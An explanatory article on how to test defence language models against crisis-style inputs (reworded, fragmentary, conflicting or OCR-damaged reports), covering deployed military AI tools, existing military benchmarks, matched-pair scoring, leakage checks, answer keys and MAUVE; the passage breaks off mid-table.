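# Testing defence language models on crisis inputs: rewording, fragmentary reports and OCR noise

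## What changes in the inputs when a crisis begins

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and it can then summarise documents, answer questions about them or draft new ones. Armed forces now use such models on a large scale, but the tests behind that use mostly rely on complete, correctly spelled documents and carefully worded questions. In a crisis, the same model may receive a radio message with missing words, two reports that contradict each other, or a poor scan of a paper log. Testing on crisis inputs means measuring how such material affects the model's answers before anyone has to rely on them.

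### Defence models and what they read

The phrase "defence language model" can mean either a general commercial model that a defence ministry runs on a protected government network, or a model fine-tuned (trained further) on military text.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, is the largest American example of the commercial sort. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added Grok for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026, according to the Pentagon's news service (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has cleared ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and says the tool supports "document-heavy" work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Chief Digital and AI Office (2026)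 counted more than 1.6 million personnel using the portal in its first six months. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer.

Maven Smart System is used closer to the fighting. This software platform, built mainly by Palantir, gathers sensor feeds and reports onto one map and lets staff select and task weapons from the same screen. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO has had its own version since 2025, which also includes language models, according to heise online's *Palantir*. Much of what Maven does is computer vision, the automatic labelling of objects in images. The language models have a narrower job. According to *What Is Maven Smart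 System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English, and a tool called Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, so the system has already been used in a crisis, although that count does not show how much the language models contributed.

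The Army's own CamoGPT, which draws on Army doctrine and training material, has gone back to research use, while the newer Army Enterprise LLM Workspace gives soldiers access to more than 23 commercial models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). The models behind all these tools change quickly. Anthropic's Claude still powered Maven's language functions when CSIS wrote, but DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. A test result applies only to the model tested, so a result from the spring may describe a model the system no longer uses.

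Fine-tuned models are smaller and mostly less visible. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe TRACLM, a family of models that an Army research centre trained on over 4,300 unclassified doctrine documents. EdgeRunner 20B, a commercial product, is an open OpenAI model trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It runs on the user's own device, and FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, give as a reason that in wartime an enemy can destroy or degrade the data centre or the network that leads to it.

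Defence language models read text that ranges from tidy to barely legible. Doctrine manuals and staff papers are long, edited and consistent. Situation reports are short accounts of what a unit has, where it is and what has happened, and units have traditionally written them as free narrative. Formatted messages look less like ordinary prose. In the one the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) used to announce its new reporting system, slashes separate the fields, acronyms are unexplained, and an email address breaks across two lines. Older or captured paper documents must first go through optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into machine-readable characters. Automatic text extraction can also introduce errors into digital files. Ruiz and Sell had to remove the stray spaces and symbols it had left in published Army manuals.

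Some of these inputs are becoming more uniform. Since 7 July 2026, Marine units have had to file situation reports through ODIN, an application inside Maven that takes structured entries instead of narrative text, and the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) expects AI to merge those entries into one continuously updated picture. This should remove much of the variation in wording, but it may also leave the system less prepared for the variation that remains. If a unit loses its connection and falls back on voice or free text, the system will have to process a kind of report it has seldom handled since the change.

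### Form, facts and vocabulary

Engineers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) concluded that distribution shift can significantly limit what AI achieves, though their data came from network intrusions and malware and involved no language models. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance when its inputs change in ways it should be able to handle.

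The last few words of that definition matter because a crisis changes text in ways that call for different behaviour. An invented report reads, "From 0600 the bridge at Checkpoint 4 carries no vehicle heavier than 20 tonnes. 2nd Company is crossing by ferry." If a staff officer asks whether a 30-tonne vehicle can use the bridge, the answer is no.

Suppose first that only the form of the text changes, and the report arrives as "BRDG CP4 NO VEH >20T FM 0600. 2 COY XING BY FERRY". It still contains every fact, so the correct answer is still no, and a model that now gets it wrong lacks robustness in the ordinary sense.

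The facts in the input can also change. The message might omit the weight limit, or a second report, timed at 0640, might declare the bridge open to all traffic. A model that still answers "no" with full confidence is then guessing, which shouldn't be counted as robustness. The model should say that the limit is missing or that the reports conflict. A test that accepts only "no" would score the better model lower.

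Events and vocabulary can also change while the text stays complete and well formed. A report might read "the bridge at Checkpoint 4 is AMBER from 0600", where AMBER is a label the engineers introduced yesterday for a 20-tonne limit. The model should apply the definition if it came with the message, but without it even a careful reader could not tell what AMBER means.

| What changes | In routine work | In a crisis | What a sound answer looks like |
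|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the text | Full sentences, standard layout, digital files | Clipped or cut-off messages, radio transcripts, poor scans | The same as before, as long as the facts remain readable |
| Facts in the text | One complete, checked account | Gaps, late corrections, conflicting reports | Different from before: it names the gap or the conflict |
| Events and vocabulary | Known units, exercises, established terms | Unfamiliar places and equipment, code names a few days old | It uses a definition from the text, or states that the term is unexplained |

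In real inputs, damage to the form of a text can also change its facts. If a bad scan turns "20 tonnes" into "70 tonnes", the sentence still reads normally but the figure is wrong. A model that answers using the wrong figure has still read the page correctly. Testers therefore need to record how each alteration changed the information as well as the characters.

The two middle columns also draw a sharper distinction than exists in practice. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, follow the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in treating relations between rival states as a continuum from cooperation to armed conflict. Headquarters receive bad scans in quiet periods too. A crisis changes how often such inputs arrive, how many defects occur together, and how much harm a mistake can do. Caballero and Jenkins point out that an invented detail, even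 in a summary, could be catastrophic if senior commanders act on it during a conflict.

### Does peacetime testing overstate crisis performance?

A test score is an average over the inputs in the test, so it can mislead if the mix of inputs changes in a crisis. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly on clean text and 70 per cent on garbled text. If one input in twenty is garbled, its overall accuracy is 89 per cent, close to its score on clean text alone. If the garbled share rises to 60 per cent, accuracy falls to 78 per cent, even though the model has not changed. The gap between the clean score and overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of input is and how much accuracy the model loses on it, neither of which a test on clean text measures.

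Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARBENCH* that existing benchmarks systematically overestimate what military models can do in the field, partly because those benchmarks assume perfect intelligence, while real combat reporting is fragmentary and contradictory. Their own test gives models the same historical scenarios with complete and with degraded information. They also fault earlier tests for ignoring the law of war and the limits of small computers in the field, so damaged inputs explain only part of the overestimate they describe.

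Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They write that test evidence supports a claim about a system in service only to the extent that the thing tested, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures match operational reality. A high score does not establish that match, so someone has to argue for it. Their paper covers agentic systems, which use tools and pursue a goal through many steps, rather than single-question chat, but the requirement applies to any test.

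Direct military experience is limited. In 2022 Ruiz and Sell's centre used T0, an open model with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to summarise and sort documents during a large Army experiment called Project Convergence. It did well in many cases, but the analysts noticed that its output faltered on text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. Nobody ran the same documents with the jargon taken out, so we don't know how much of the trouble the jargon caused. T0 also predates ChatGPT and is tiny by present standards.

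Combat data are also scarce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists that scarcity among the limits on AI for military decisions, along with commanders' difficulty getting accurate information about enemy forces and even their own. Both problems affect the test as much as the model. A tester without good records of past crises has little to build realistic questions from.

One could reasonably object that the 20-point loss in the arithmetic above is too large. Language models learn from web text, books, code and much else, as CSIS notes, and the web is full of misspellings, slang, abbreviations and broken formatting. A clipped message may be missing from the official test but still resemble some of the millions of forum posts a model was trained on. On this view, what matters is how much crisis inputs differ from the training data, and they may differ from it much less than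 from the test data. If so, the loss might be two points, or zero.

This objection has real force for the form of the text, and only measurement can settle it there. It is much weaker when information is missing or new. Broad training cannot supply a weight limit that dropped out of a message, or the meaning of a label that engineers invented after training ended. Skill with messy text may even do harm in these cases, if it makes a model miss a gap that a less practised reader would have noticed. Ruiz and Sell's own experience is also a reason for some caution. They first assumed that a model with broad training would need little cleaning of the Army text they fed it, so they did almost none. For the next version they cut out tables of contents and reference lists, and for the one after that they rewrote the whole collection as questions and answers. The later models did better. But the team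 also changed the underlying model each time, and they cleaned training text, not the questions that users ask, so this is weak evidence at most.

No published study appears to have run the same defence model on real peacetime traffic and real crisis traffic, which would be the obvious test. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. FitzGerald and colleagues cite national security for withholding even their test questions, which are based on official doctrine. The evidence therefore comes from clean test items that testers have damaged in known ways, and from civilian analogues such as OCR errors in non-military documents.

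This has some advantages over testing on real crisis traffic. Real crisis traffic would differ from peacetime traffic in both its questions and the condition of its text, so a lower score might only mean that the questions were harder. Much of it would also lack an answer key. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Spot Report Agent, built for the World Cup security task force, that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This result comes from live use, but it doesn't include a measure of whether the reports were right.

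### Comparing a model with itself

Constructed variants keep the question the same, which avoids the problem of unequal questions. A matched pair is a clean item and its variant, both answered by the same model under the same settings. For example, one pair consists of the bridge report in full sentences and the same report in clipped capitals, each followed by the question about the 30-tonne vehicle.

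Suppose a tester builds ten of these pairs, and the model answers eight of the clean items and seven of the variants correctly. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the clean items minus the accuracy on their variants, here 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points.

The accuracy drop of 10 per cent understates how many answers changed. In two of the ten matched pairs, the model was right on the clean version and wrong on the clipped one, and in another it was wrong on the clean version and right on the clipped one. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the answer is right on one version and wrong on the other, so here it is 30 per cent. If *a* pairs go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, out of *n* pairs, the accuracy drop is (*a* − *b*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n*. A model could therefore show no accuracy drop and still go from right to wrong on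 a fifth of its questions, if it went from wrong to right on another fifth.

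## Building the clean test set and specifying the crisis conditions

If the clean question in a matched pair is ambiguous, or appeared in the model's training data, the gap between the clean and damaged scores reflects more than the damage to the text. Most of the work therefore comes before the tester damages any text. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on automated tests of language models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026, starts with defining the objective and selecting the test, then covers running it and reporting the results.

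### Choosing the task

The objective should name a job that staff actually give the model. "Supports intelligence work" is too vague to grade. "Reads a short patrol report and answers factual questions about it" is narrow enough, and this invented item fits it:

> At 0640 on 14 March, 12 fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading north; reported by Patrol B.

The question is how many trucks crossed, which way they were heading, and when. The answer has three short parts, all stated in the sentence, that a grader can mark separately. Each part is also open to a different problem, since a scanner can misread the number, a radio can drop the direction, and a later message can correct the time. The answer doesn't need to include who reported the trucks, but the patrol's name will matter once a second patrol gives a conflicting report.

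This item tests reading, while other questions test knowledge, such as the one Ruiz and Sell put to their TRACLM model about the eight principles of sustainment (the Army's term for supply and support). A knowledge question comes with no report, so the tester can damage only the question itself. Both types are legitimate, but they need separate scores because handling a misspelled question about doctrine does not show that a model can read a broken message.

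A real test needs many such items, and the number depends on how small a drop it has to detect.

### Writing down the conditions

"Messages will be messy" is not a specification. For each condition the tester needs to state what changes, by how much, and how often it is likely to happen. A first plan for the Kell Bridge task might look like this, with invented severity levels:

| Condition | Mild | Severe | Where to look for real frequencies |
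|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Same facts, different order | Same facts in unit shorthand | Message logs from several units |
| New terms | One new name, with a definition | One new name, no definition | Code-name lists from past exercises |
| Missing or conflicting facts | One fact absent | Two reports that disagree | Corrections and follow-up queries in logs |
| Broken messages | 1 word in 20 lost | 1 word in 4 lost | Radio recordings and transcripts |
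| Poor scans | 1 character in 100 wrong | 1 character in 10 wrong | A hand-checked sample of scanned pages |

The tester should take the severity levels from records wherever records exist, and set them before running any model. Someone who chooses them afterwards can get almost any result, because nearly every model passes if the damage is light enough and fails if it is heavy enough.

Frequency belongs in a separate column because it is the least certain number in the plan. If testers report a score for each condition and severity, rather than only a combined score, a headquarters can recalculate the overall figure when its guess about how often each one occurs turns out wrong.

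### Four military test sets

Writing clean items by hand is slow, so existing test sets are worth checking first. Four projects have published enough detail about their military test sets to compare them. Ruiz and Sell built MilBench to grade TRACLM, and the developers of EdgeRunner 20B made four sets for their own model. Park, In and colleagues (*SALUTE*, 2026) built SALUTE-Bench from American doctrine and ten years of official defence news, along with their own model, Salute-LLM. The Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided most of the funding. Johns, Jin and colleagues (*ARMOR 2025*, 2026) turned the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation into questions and tested 21 models on them.

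| Test set | Content | Size | Format and grading | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilBench (Ruiz and Sell) | Army sentences and paragraphs; officers' exam questions | Four tasks of 10,000 records, plus 577 exam questions | Multiple choice, scored by accuracy | Closed |
| EdgeRunner sets (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations, general military knowledge | 180, 446, 142 and 5,000 questions | Free answers, graded by a judge model | Hidden; US service members and civil servants may request an audit |
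| SALUTE-Bench (Park and colleagues) | Doctrine and defence news | 2,638 open and 973 multiple-choice questions | Judge model for open answers, accuracy for multiple choice | Release planned for approved researchers only |
| ARMOR 2025 (Johns and colleagues) | Law of war, rules of engagement, ethics rules | 519 questions | Three options, with accuracy and refusals counted separately | Sample questions in the paper, no download link |

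A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. Two further tests grade decisions more than facts. *MA-Bench* (2026) scores operational plans against a rubric, and Li and colleagues tested nine models on WARBENCH's 136 scenarios from wars since 1945.

None of the four sets in the table is publicly available to download. Park and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for an outside test for Salute-LLM. MilBench is closed by design, they found no downloadable version of WARBENCH, and a test of Joint Staff knowledge is available only to eligible government or allied personnel. A defence ministry may be able to obtain some of these sets, but most other testers will have to write their own items and borrow only the methods.

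Even with access, the existing benchmarks suit this purpose poorly. MilBench's four large tasks contain text that could be damaged, but they require judgements that staff officers rarely need to make, such as whether one sentence follows another or paraphrases a paragraph. MilBench's exam questions, and most of the questions in ARMOR, test knowledge of rules the model should already have learned. Johns and colleagues say that their test leaves out contested communications and real-time sensor uncertainty.

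The grading is also a problem, because neither MilBench nor ARMOR lets a model abstain by replying that the input does not support an answer. MilBench takes the five words or word-pieces the model rates most likely to come next, discards any that aren't valid answer letters, and counts the most likely one left. A model about to reply "Unclear" may therefore get credit for a B. ARMOR records any reply that doesn't map to A, B or C as a refusal, which normally means that a safety rule or content filter stopped the model. This did little harm on complete questions, where the model that refused most often refused 9 of the 519. On damaged questions, it would count replies that point out missing information and replies blocked by a filter reacting to the word "hostile" as the same thing. A tester who reuses these formats should add the option "the text does not say" to both halves of every pair,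 so that both have the same options.

The EdgeRunner sets avoid this difficulty by allowing free answers. But FitzGerald and colleagues publish only their model's error rate relative to GPT-5's, not the underlying scores, so outsiders have no clean accuracy to compare with accuracy on degraded inputs. The relative figures are also imprecise on the smaller sets. With both models at medium reasoning effort, EdgeRunner made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 on the 142 cyber questions, but the standard error was 56 points, so the result counts as a tie.

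### What a quality filter removes

SALUTE-Bench has the most thoroughly documented selection process of the four, and that process shows how good practice for clean items can exclude crisis inputs. After rejecting any passage that was "too fragmentary" or could not stand on its own, Park and colleagues set aside 1,200 passages and had a language model write questions about them. GPT-5 then scored each open question from 1 to 5 on whether it was clear, whether it could be answered from the passage alone, and whether the passage supported the reference answer. Questions scoring below 4 were removed, which left 2,638 of the 8,163 open questions (32 per cent). The multiple-choice questions also had to pass a difficulty check, and only 12 per cent did.

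Filtering out unclear or unanswerable questions suits the clean half of a matched pair, because if a question is unclear before any damage, a wrong answer afterwards tells us very little. A tester must never run the same filter on the variants, though. It would remove cut-off radio messages, which are fragmentary by definition, and questions about direction paired with reports that omit the direction of travel. MilBench has a smaller version of this problem, since Ruiz and Sell dropped every record with a long run of underscores or any character outside the basic English set, and such stray characters are common in bad scans.

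The published counts combine questions that failed for being unclear with those that failed for a weak answer, so they don't show how much untidy material the SALUTE filter removed. The filter kept a smaller share of the open news questions (28 per cent) than of the doctrine ones (37 per cent).

Salute-LLM also scored higher on news questions than on doctrine questions. Weighted by the number of questions in each task, its published task scores average 83.0 per cent on multiple-choice doctrine questions and 92.0 per cent on multiple-choice news questions. On open questions it scored 60.1 for doctrine and 70.1 for news. These open-question scores are the judge model's average marks on a 100-point scale, not percentages of correct answers.

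The model probably scores higher on news because the news questions are easier, not because it copes well with unfolding events. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size and family with no defence training, has nearly the same gap, scoring 74.1 per cent on doctrine and 83.7 per cent on news. The news consists of articles and press releases from official sites, which press officers write and edit after the event. A score of 92 per cent on that material is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would handle a first report from a patrol.

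### Checking for leakage

Leakage, or contamination, means that a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. A leaked question inflates an ordinary test score, but in a matched-pair test it can bias the accuracy drop in either direction.

Suppose a model that has not seen the test items in training correctly answers 70 of 100 clean items and 60 of their variants, a drop of 10 points. Now suppose 20 of those items leak into its training data, so that it gets all 20 right in their clean form. The clean score rises to 76. If the memorised answers don't carry over to the damaged variants, the variant score stays at 60 and the drop looks like 16 points. If they do carry over, the variant score rises to 68 and the drop shrinks to 8. The tester sees only the final figure and can't tell which happened.

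With a fine-tuned model, the developer can search the training data. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for exact copies of their test questions and answers among the training records, then for close matches, and removed what they found. This catches copies, but it can miss a training question that covers the same paragraph in other words. The risk is real here, because an adapted version of the pipeline that wrote the training questions also produced three of the four test sets. (A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch.)

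Park and colleagues went further and kept the 1,200 source passages themselves out of Salute-LLM's training data. This deals with reworded duplicates, but only in the text they added. Their base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, may well have been trained on the same public manuals from the web.

Whether overlap between training and test data matters depends on the task. An army wants its model to have read the manuals, but a model trained on the exam questions themselves has an unfair advantage. Some of MilBench's exam questions come from online study guides that reproduce old Staff College tests, and any model with broad web training could have seen them. On another MilBench task, deciding whether one sentence follows another, TRACLM's third version scored 85.6 per cent against 59.5 for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 8B. Llama did better on the exam questions, 72.9 to 69.9. TRACLM's training text and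 MilBench's sentence tasks both derive from Army doctrine, so familiarity with the text may explain part of TRACLM's lead on the sentence task, though it may also have learned how Army writers connect their sentences.

Testers cannot search the training data of commercial models, so the safest course is to write new items, keep them off the internet and avoid reusing them for long. NIST (2026) has started a programme that applies the same idea on a larger scale, testing models on hidden data in a closed environment, but its first tasks are in image analysis. A model that can search the web may also find published answers during the test, a risk that NIST distinguishes from training leakage. Switching off web access prevents this, but if the real system will have web access, the items must not be online.

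Testers can also easily check reading items for leakage by asking each question without its report. Nobody could know how many fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge without the report, so a model that replies "12, heading north, at 0640 on 14 March" must have been exposed to the item before. On multiple-choice questions, a model will get some answers right by luck, about one in three if there are three options, so only a score well above that points to leakage.

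### Fixing the answer key

The answer key for the clean item is 12, north, and 0640 on 14 March. The tester also lists other acceptable forms, such as "twelve" or "northbound", and decides in advance whether to accept a time without a date. Answers this short can be scored against the list without a judge model.

Each variant needs a key of its own. For every fact in the question, the answer is unchanged, changed or no longer recoverable, and people who see only the variant decide which. A recoverable answer is one that a careful reader could still give from the variant alone. Here is the rule applied to four variants of the Kell Bridge report:

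| Variant | How many | Which way | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patrol B saw a dozen fuel trucks go north over Kell Bridge at 0640 on 14 March." | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "At 0640 on 14 March, 12 fuel trucks crossed Kell Bri" | Unchanged | Not recoverable | Unchanged |
| The clean report plus "Correction from Patrol B: trucks were heading south." | Unchanged | Changed to south | Unchanged |
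| The clean report with "72" in place of "12" | Changed to 72 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The readers must not have seen the clean report, because anyone who knows that the trucks went north tends to read "north" into a message that no longer contains it. Each reader therefore gets only one version of each item. At least two readers should answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

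If the answer cannot be recovered, abstaining counts as correct and guessing counts as wrong, even if the guess matches the original. A model that answers "north" to the cut-off message gets no credit for the direction. The number and the time are still required, so a model that declines the whole question loses two marks.

The last variant raises the same problem as the misread weight limit earlier, because the page shows 72 trucks but the true number is 12. The tester should grade the model against 72 but keep the original 12 on file, since a commander needs to know how often the whole chain, including the scanner, delivers a false number. The tester should be suspicious of a model that answers 12. Nothing on the page supports that figure, so the model has either guessed or seen the item elsewhere.

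Existing military tests settle their answer keys differently. Five practitioners checked 400 of SALUTE-Bench's questions, and all 400 passed under a rule that allowed each question to fail one criterion. The practitioners could see the source passage and the proposed answer, which is reasonable for clean items but would spoil the key for variants. Johns and colleagues had several people review some of their questions and removed those on which the reviewers disagreed. This also suits clean items, but disagreement over variants often marks borderline cases, such as a smudged digit that half the readers can make out. Removing these cases would make the test easier than a real crisis, so it is better to keep them and report their results separately.

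The readers should also have roughly the same background as the people who will use the system, because a civilian annotator may not understand a message like "2 COY XING BY FERRY" as readily as a signaller would.

### Comparing the variants with real traffic

Damaging text by rule can produce errors that never occur in the field. Random letter swaps, for instance, look like neither a cut-off transmission nor a worn page. One check is the MAUVE score, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed to compare machine-written with human-written text, but which works on any two collections of text.

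MAUVE first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. It then sorts the real crisis messages and the variants into shared clusters and calculates what fraction of each collection falls into each cluster. It penalises the variants for missing something that happens in the field, for example if half of the real messages but almost none of the variants fall into a cluster of clipped radio reports. It also penalises them for including something that doesn't happen, for example if a third of the variants fall into a cluster of scrambled letters that contains no real messages.

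*P*ⱼ is the share of real messages in cluster *j*, and *Q*ⱼ is the share of variants. Each distribution is compared with a blend of the two, *R*ⱼ = λ*P*ⱼ + (1 − λ)*Q*ⱼ with λ between 0 and 1, because comparing *P* and *Q* directly would give an infinite distance whenever a cluster held texts from only one side. The distance from the real messages to the blend is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P*|*R*) = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ log(*P*ⱼ/*R*ⱼ), and KL(*Q*|*R*) is the same measure for the variants. Each value of λ gives one point, with coordinates exp(−*c*·KL(*Q*|*R*)) and exp(−*c*·KL(*P*|*R*)), where *c* is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It ranges from near 0 for collections with almost nothing in common to 1 for identical ones.

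In April 2026, Seegmiller and Preum published *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, which applied MAUVE to real requests. The requests came from WildChat, a collection of questions that members of the public sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Seegmiller and Preum split the English ones by date, type of user and place. This gave 192 settings, each with one group of prompts for training and a different group for testing. They trained three small open models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

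In each setting two models answered the same 100 test prompts. One had trained on the mismatched group. The other, which they call the oracle, had trained on prompts from the same group as the test, though not on the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better. The "loss rate" is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched model lost. Averaged over the three base models, the results were:

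| What separates training from test prompts | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

In their summary, Seegmiller and Preum report "large performance drops (73% average loss)", meaning that the mismatched model came second in 73 per cent of comparisons. The study does not measure how many of that model's answers were wrong. A model can have a high loss rate without any drop in accuracy. For example, if two models answered every question correctly but the judge slightly preferred the style of one each time, the other would have a loss rate of 100 per cent and an accuracy drop of zero.

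The table also shows that MAUVE scores do not rank the comparisons by harm. Prompts from different types of user resembled each other more than prompts from different times (0.61 against 0.54), yet the loss rate was about twice as high for the user comparisons. This may be partly because the oracle in the time comparisons trained on every month up to the test month, so the two models had learned from many of the same months. In the other comparisons, their training prompts came from separate groups.

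Defence testers can borrow the idea of a baseline from Seegmiller and Preum, who also compared random samples from the whole collection. These scored 0.96, which shows the score to expect when there is no real difference between two sets of 1,000 prompts. Testers can get their own baseline by randomly splitting a store of real exercise messages into two halves and scoring one against the other. When compared with real messages, the variants should score close to this baseline, and closer than the clean items do. A few dozen messages won't be enough, since Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts for each experiment.

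A high MAUVE score would not show whether the facts are correct, because MAUVE compares only the general character of two collections. A report of 72 fuel trucks would almost certainly fall into the same cluster as a report of 12.

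## Testing on reworded questions and reports

Rewording should change only the form of a report, so the answer key for the original still applies. Wording varies a lot in a crisis because staff from several units share one system, replacements don't know the local style, and people type questions in a hurry. Most published experiments on rewording use exam questions about science and general knowledge, so nearly all the evidence comes from civilian tasks.

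### Writing the rewordings

A tester can make paraphrases by rule, get them from a language model, or ask people to write them. A rule makes the same change to every item, such as replacing "crossed" with "went over" or moving the time to the end of the sentence. The tester knows exactly what changed, but the paraphrases are stiff and vary little.

Language models reword text faster and more inventively. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 exam questions. They instructed it to keep the meaning, avoid negations and complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Completing fragments makes sense for exam questions, but it would turn a crisis report such as "2 COY XING BY FERRY" back into a full sentence. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026),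 in *Brittlebench*, warn that a language model's rewrite may also make a question easier, either because it standardises the language or because models perform better on model-written text.

A language model can therefore write the mild rewording in the Kell Bridge plan (the same facts in a different order), but people, such as signallers or watchkeepers, should write the severe version in unit shorthand. It helps to give them a list of facts instead of the clean sentence, whose wording could influence theirs.

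Testers can produce many versions of a long briefing from a small amount of human writing. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, wrote two alternatives for each line of a briefing, then picked one of the three versions of each line at random. With this method, 20 new lines give a ten-line briefing 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions.

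### Checking that the meaning survived

A paraphrase can change the meaning without looking wrong. Here is the Kell Bridge report again, with one sound rewording and one faulty one:

| Version | Text | When did the trucks cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "At 0640 on 14 March, 12 fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge heading north; reported by Patrol B." | 0640 on 14 March |
| Sound | "Heading north, 12 fuel trucks crossed Kell Bridge at 0640 on 14 March, according to Patrol B." | 0640 on 14 March |
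| Faulty | "At 0640 on 14 March, Patrol B reported that 12 fuel trucks had crossed Kell Bridge heading north." | Not recoverable |

In the faulty version, 0640 is the time of the report, and the trucks crossed at some unknown time before it, so the old answer key is no longer correct. Rewording the question can cause the same problem. If "Which way were they heading?" becomes "Which direction did they come from?", the right answer changes from north to south.

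Automatic checks are likely to miss such errors. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, accepted a paraphrase if it was not empty, differed from the original and was at least 60 per cent of its length. The faulty sentence above would pass all three checks. He also read some of the paraphrases and found that the model had added or dropped information in some of them.

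Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, built stricter filters that required each paraphrase to make the requested type of change, keep the meaning and sound like something a person would write. The team compared the filters' results with human judgements of 4,452 paraphrases. The filters worked well for changes of preposition and for formal style, but badly for changes between active and passive voice, where people approved only 43 per cent of the paraphrases that the filters let through. Some of the paraphrases people rejected had only failed to change the voice, which leaves the facts intact, but others had lost content.

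Annotators also disagree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators after allowing for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For preposition changes it was 0.76 and 0.92, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases, but for synonyms it was only 0.23 and 0.16. This may be partly because the annotators had to judge how natural a sentence sounded as well as what it meant. Romanou and colleagues ask only whether the rewording leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps everything needed to reach it. That narrower question suits a defence test better, and it is close to what the blind readers already decide when they set the key for each variant.

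### Running every wording

A model can give different answers even to an unchanged question, partly because of a setting called the sampling temperature. At each step the model gives every possible next word or word-piece a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the model gives "north" a probability of 60 per cent, "south" 30 and "east" 10. At *T* = 0.5 the figures become 78, 20 and 2. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the most likely word.

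Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, but not all of it. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, still saw answers change between identical runs, and some reasoning models don't let the user set a temperature. The researchers therefore ran each unchanged prompt twice and used the difference as a baseline. Defence testers should do the same, and should also run the model at the temperature the real system uses.

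Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 clean questions correctly, and scores 88, 91, 86, 89 and 81 on five rewordings of the whole set. The mean of the five is 87, an average drop of 3 points, but the worst wording lowers the score by 9. If a commander's staff write in that style, the model will answer only 81 of the 100 correctly, so the test report should give the mean, the range and the worst score. It should also give the number of rewordings, because the worst score tends to fall as a tester tries more of them.

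These figures don't show how many questions the model answered correctly in all five rewordings. In the example, the model made 65 errors across the rewordings. It could have answered as few as 35 questions correctly in all five, if every error fell on a different question, or as many as 81, if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

Romanou and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording with a brittleness score. For each question *i*, let *pᵢ* be the share of wordings the model answers correctly. The total variance of the right-or-wrong results is the variance of *pᵢ* between questions plus the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is the variance within questions. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total. Two models can both average 80 per cent, yet one that always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong has a brittleness of 0, while one that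 gets every question right in four wordings out of five has a brittleness of 1. In their tests, the score was roughly a half for most open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. They tested typing errors and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases, and ran each prompt only once, so some of the variance may be chance.

### How far published scores fell

The clearest drops come from Navarro Carranza's test of two seven-billion-parameter models. He used about 300 questions from each of two school-science sets and gave each model one paraphrase of each question, written by the other model.

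| Model | Question set | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
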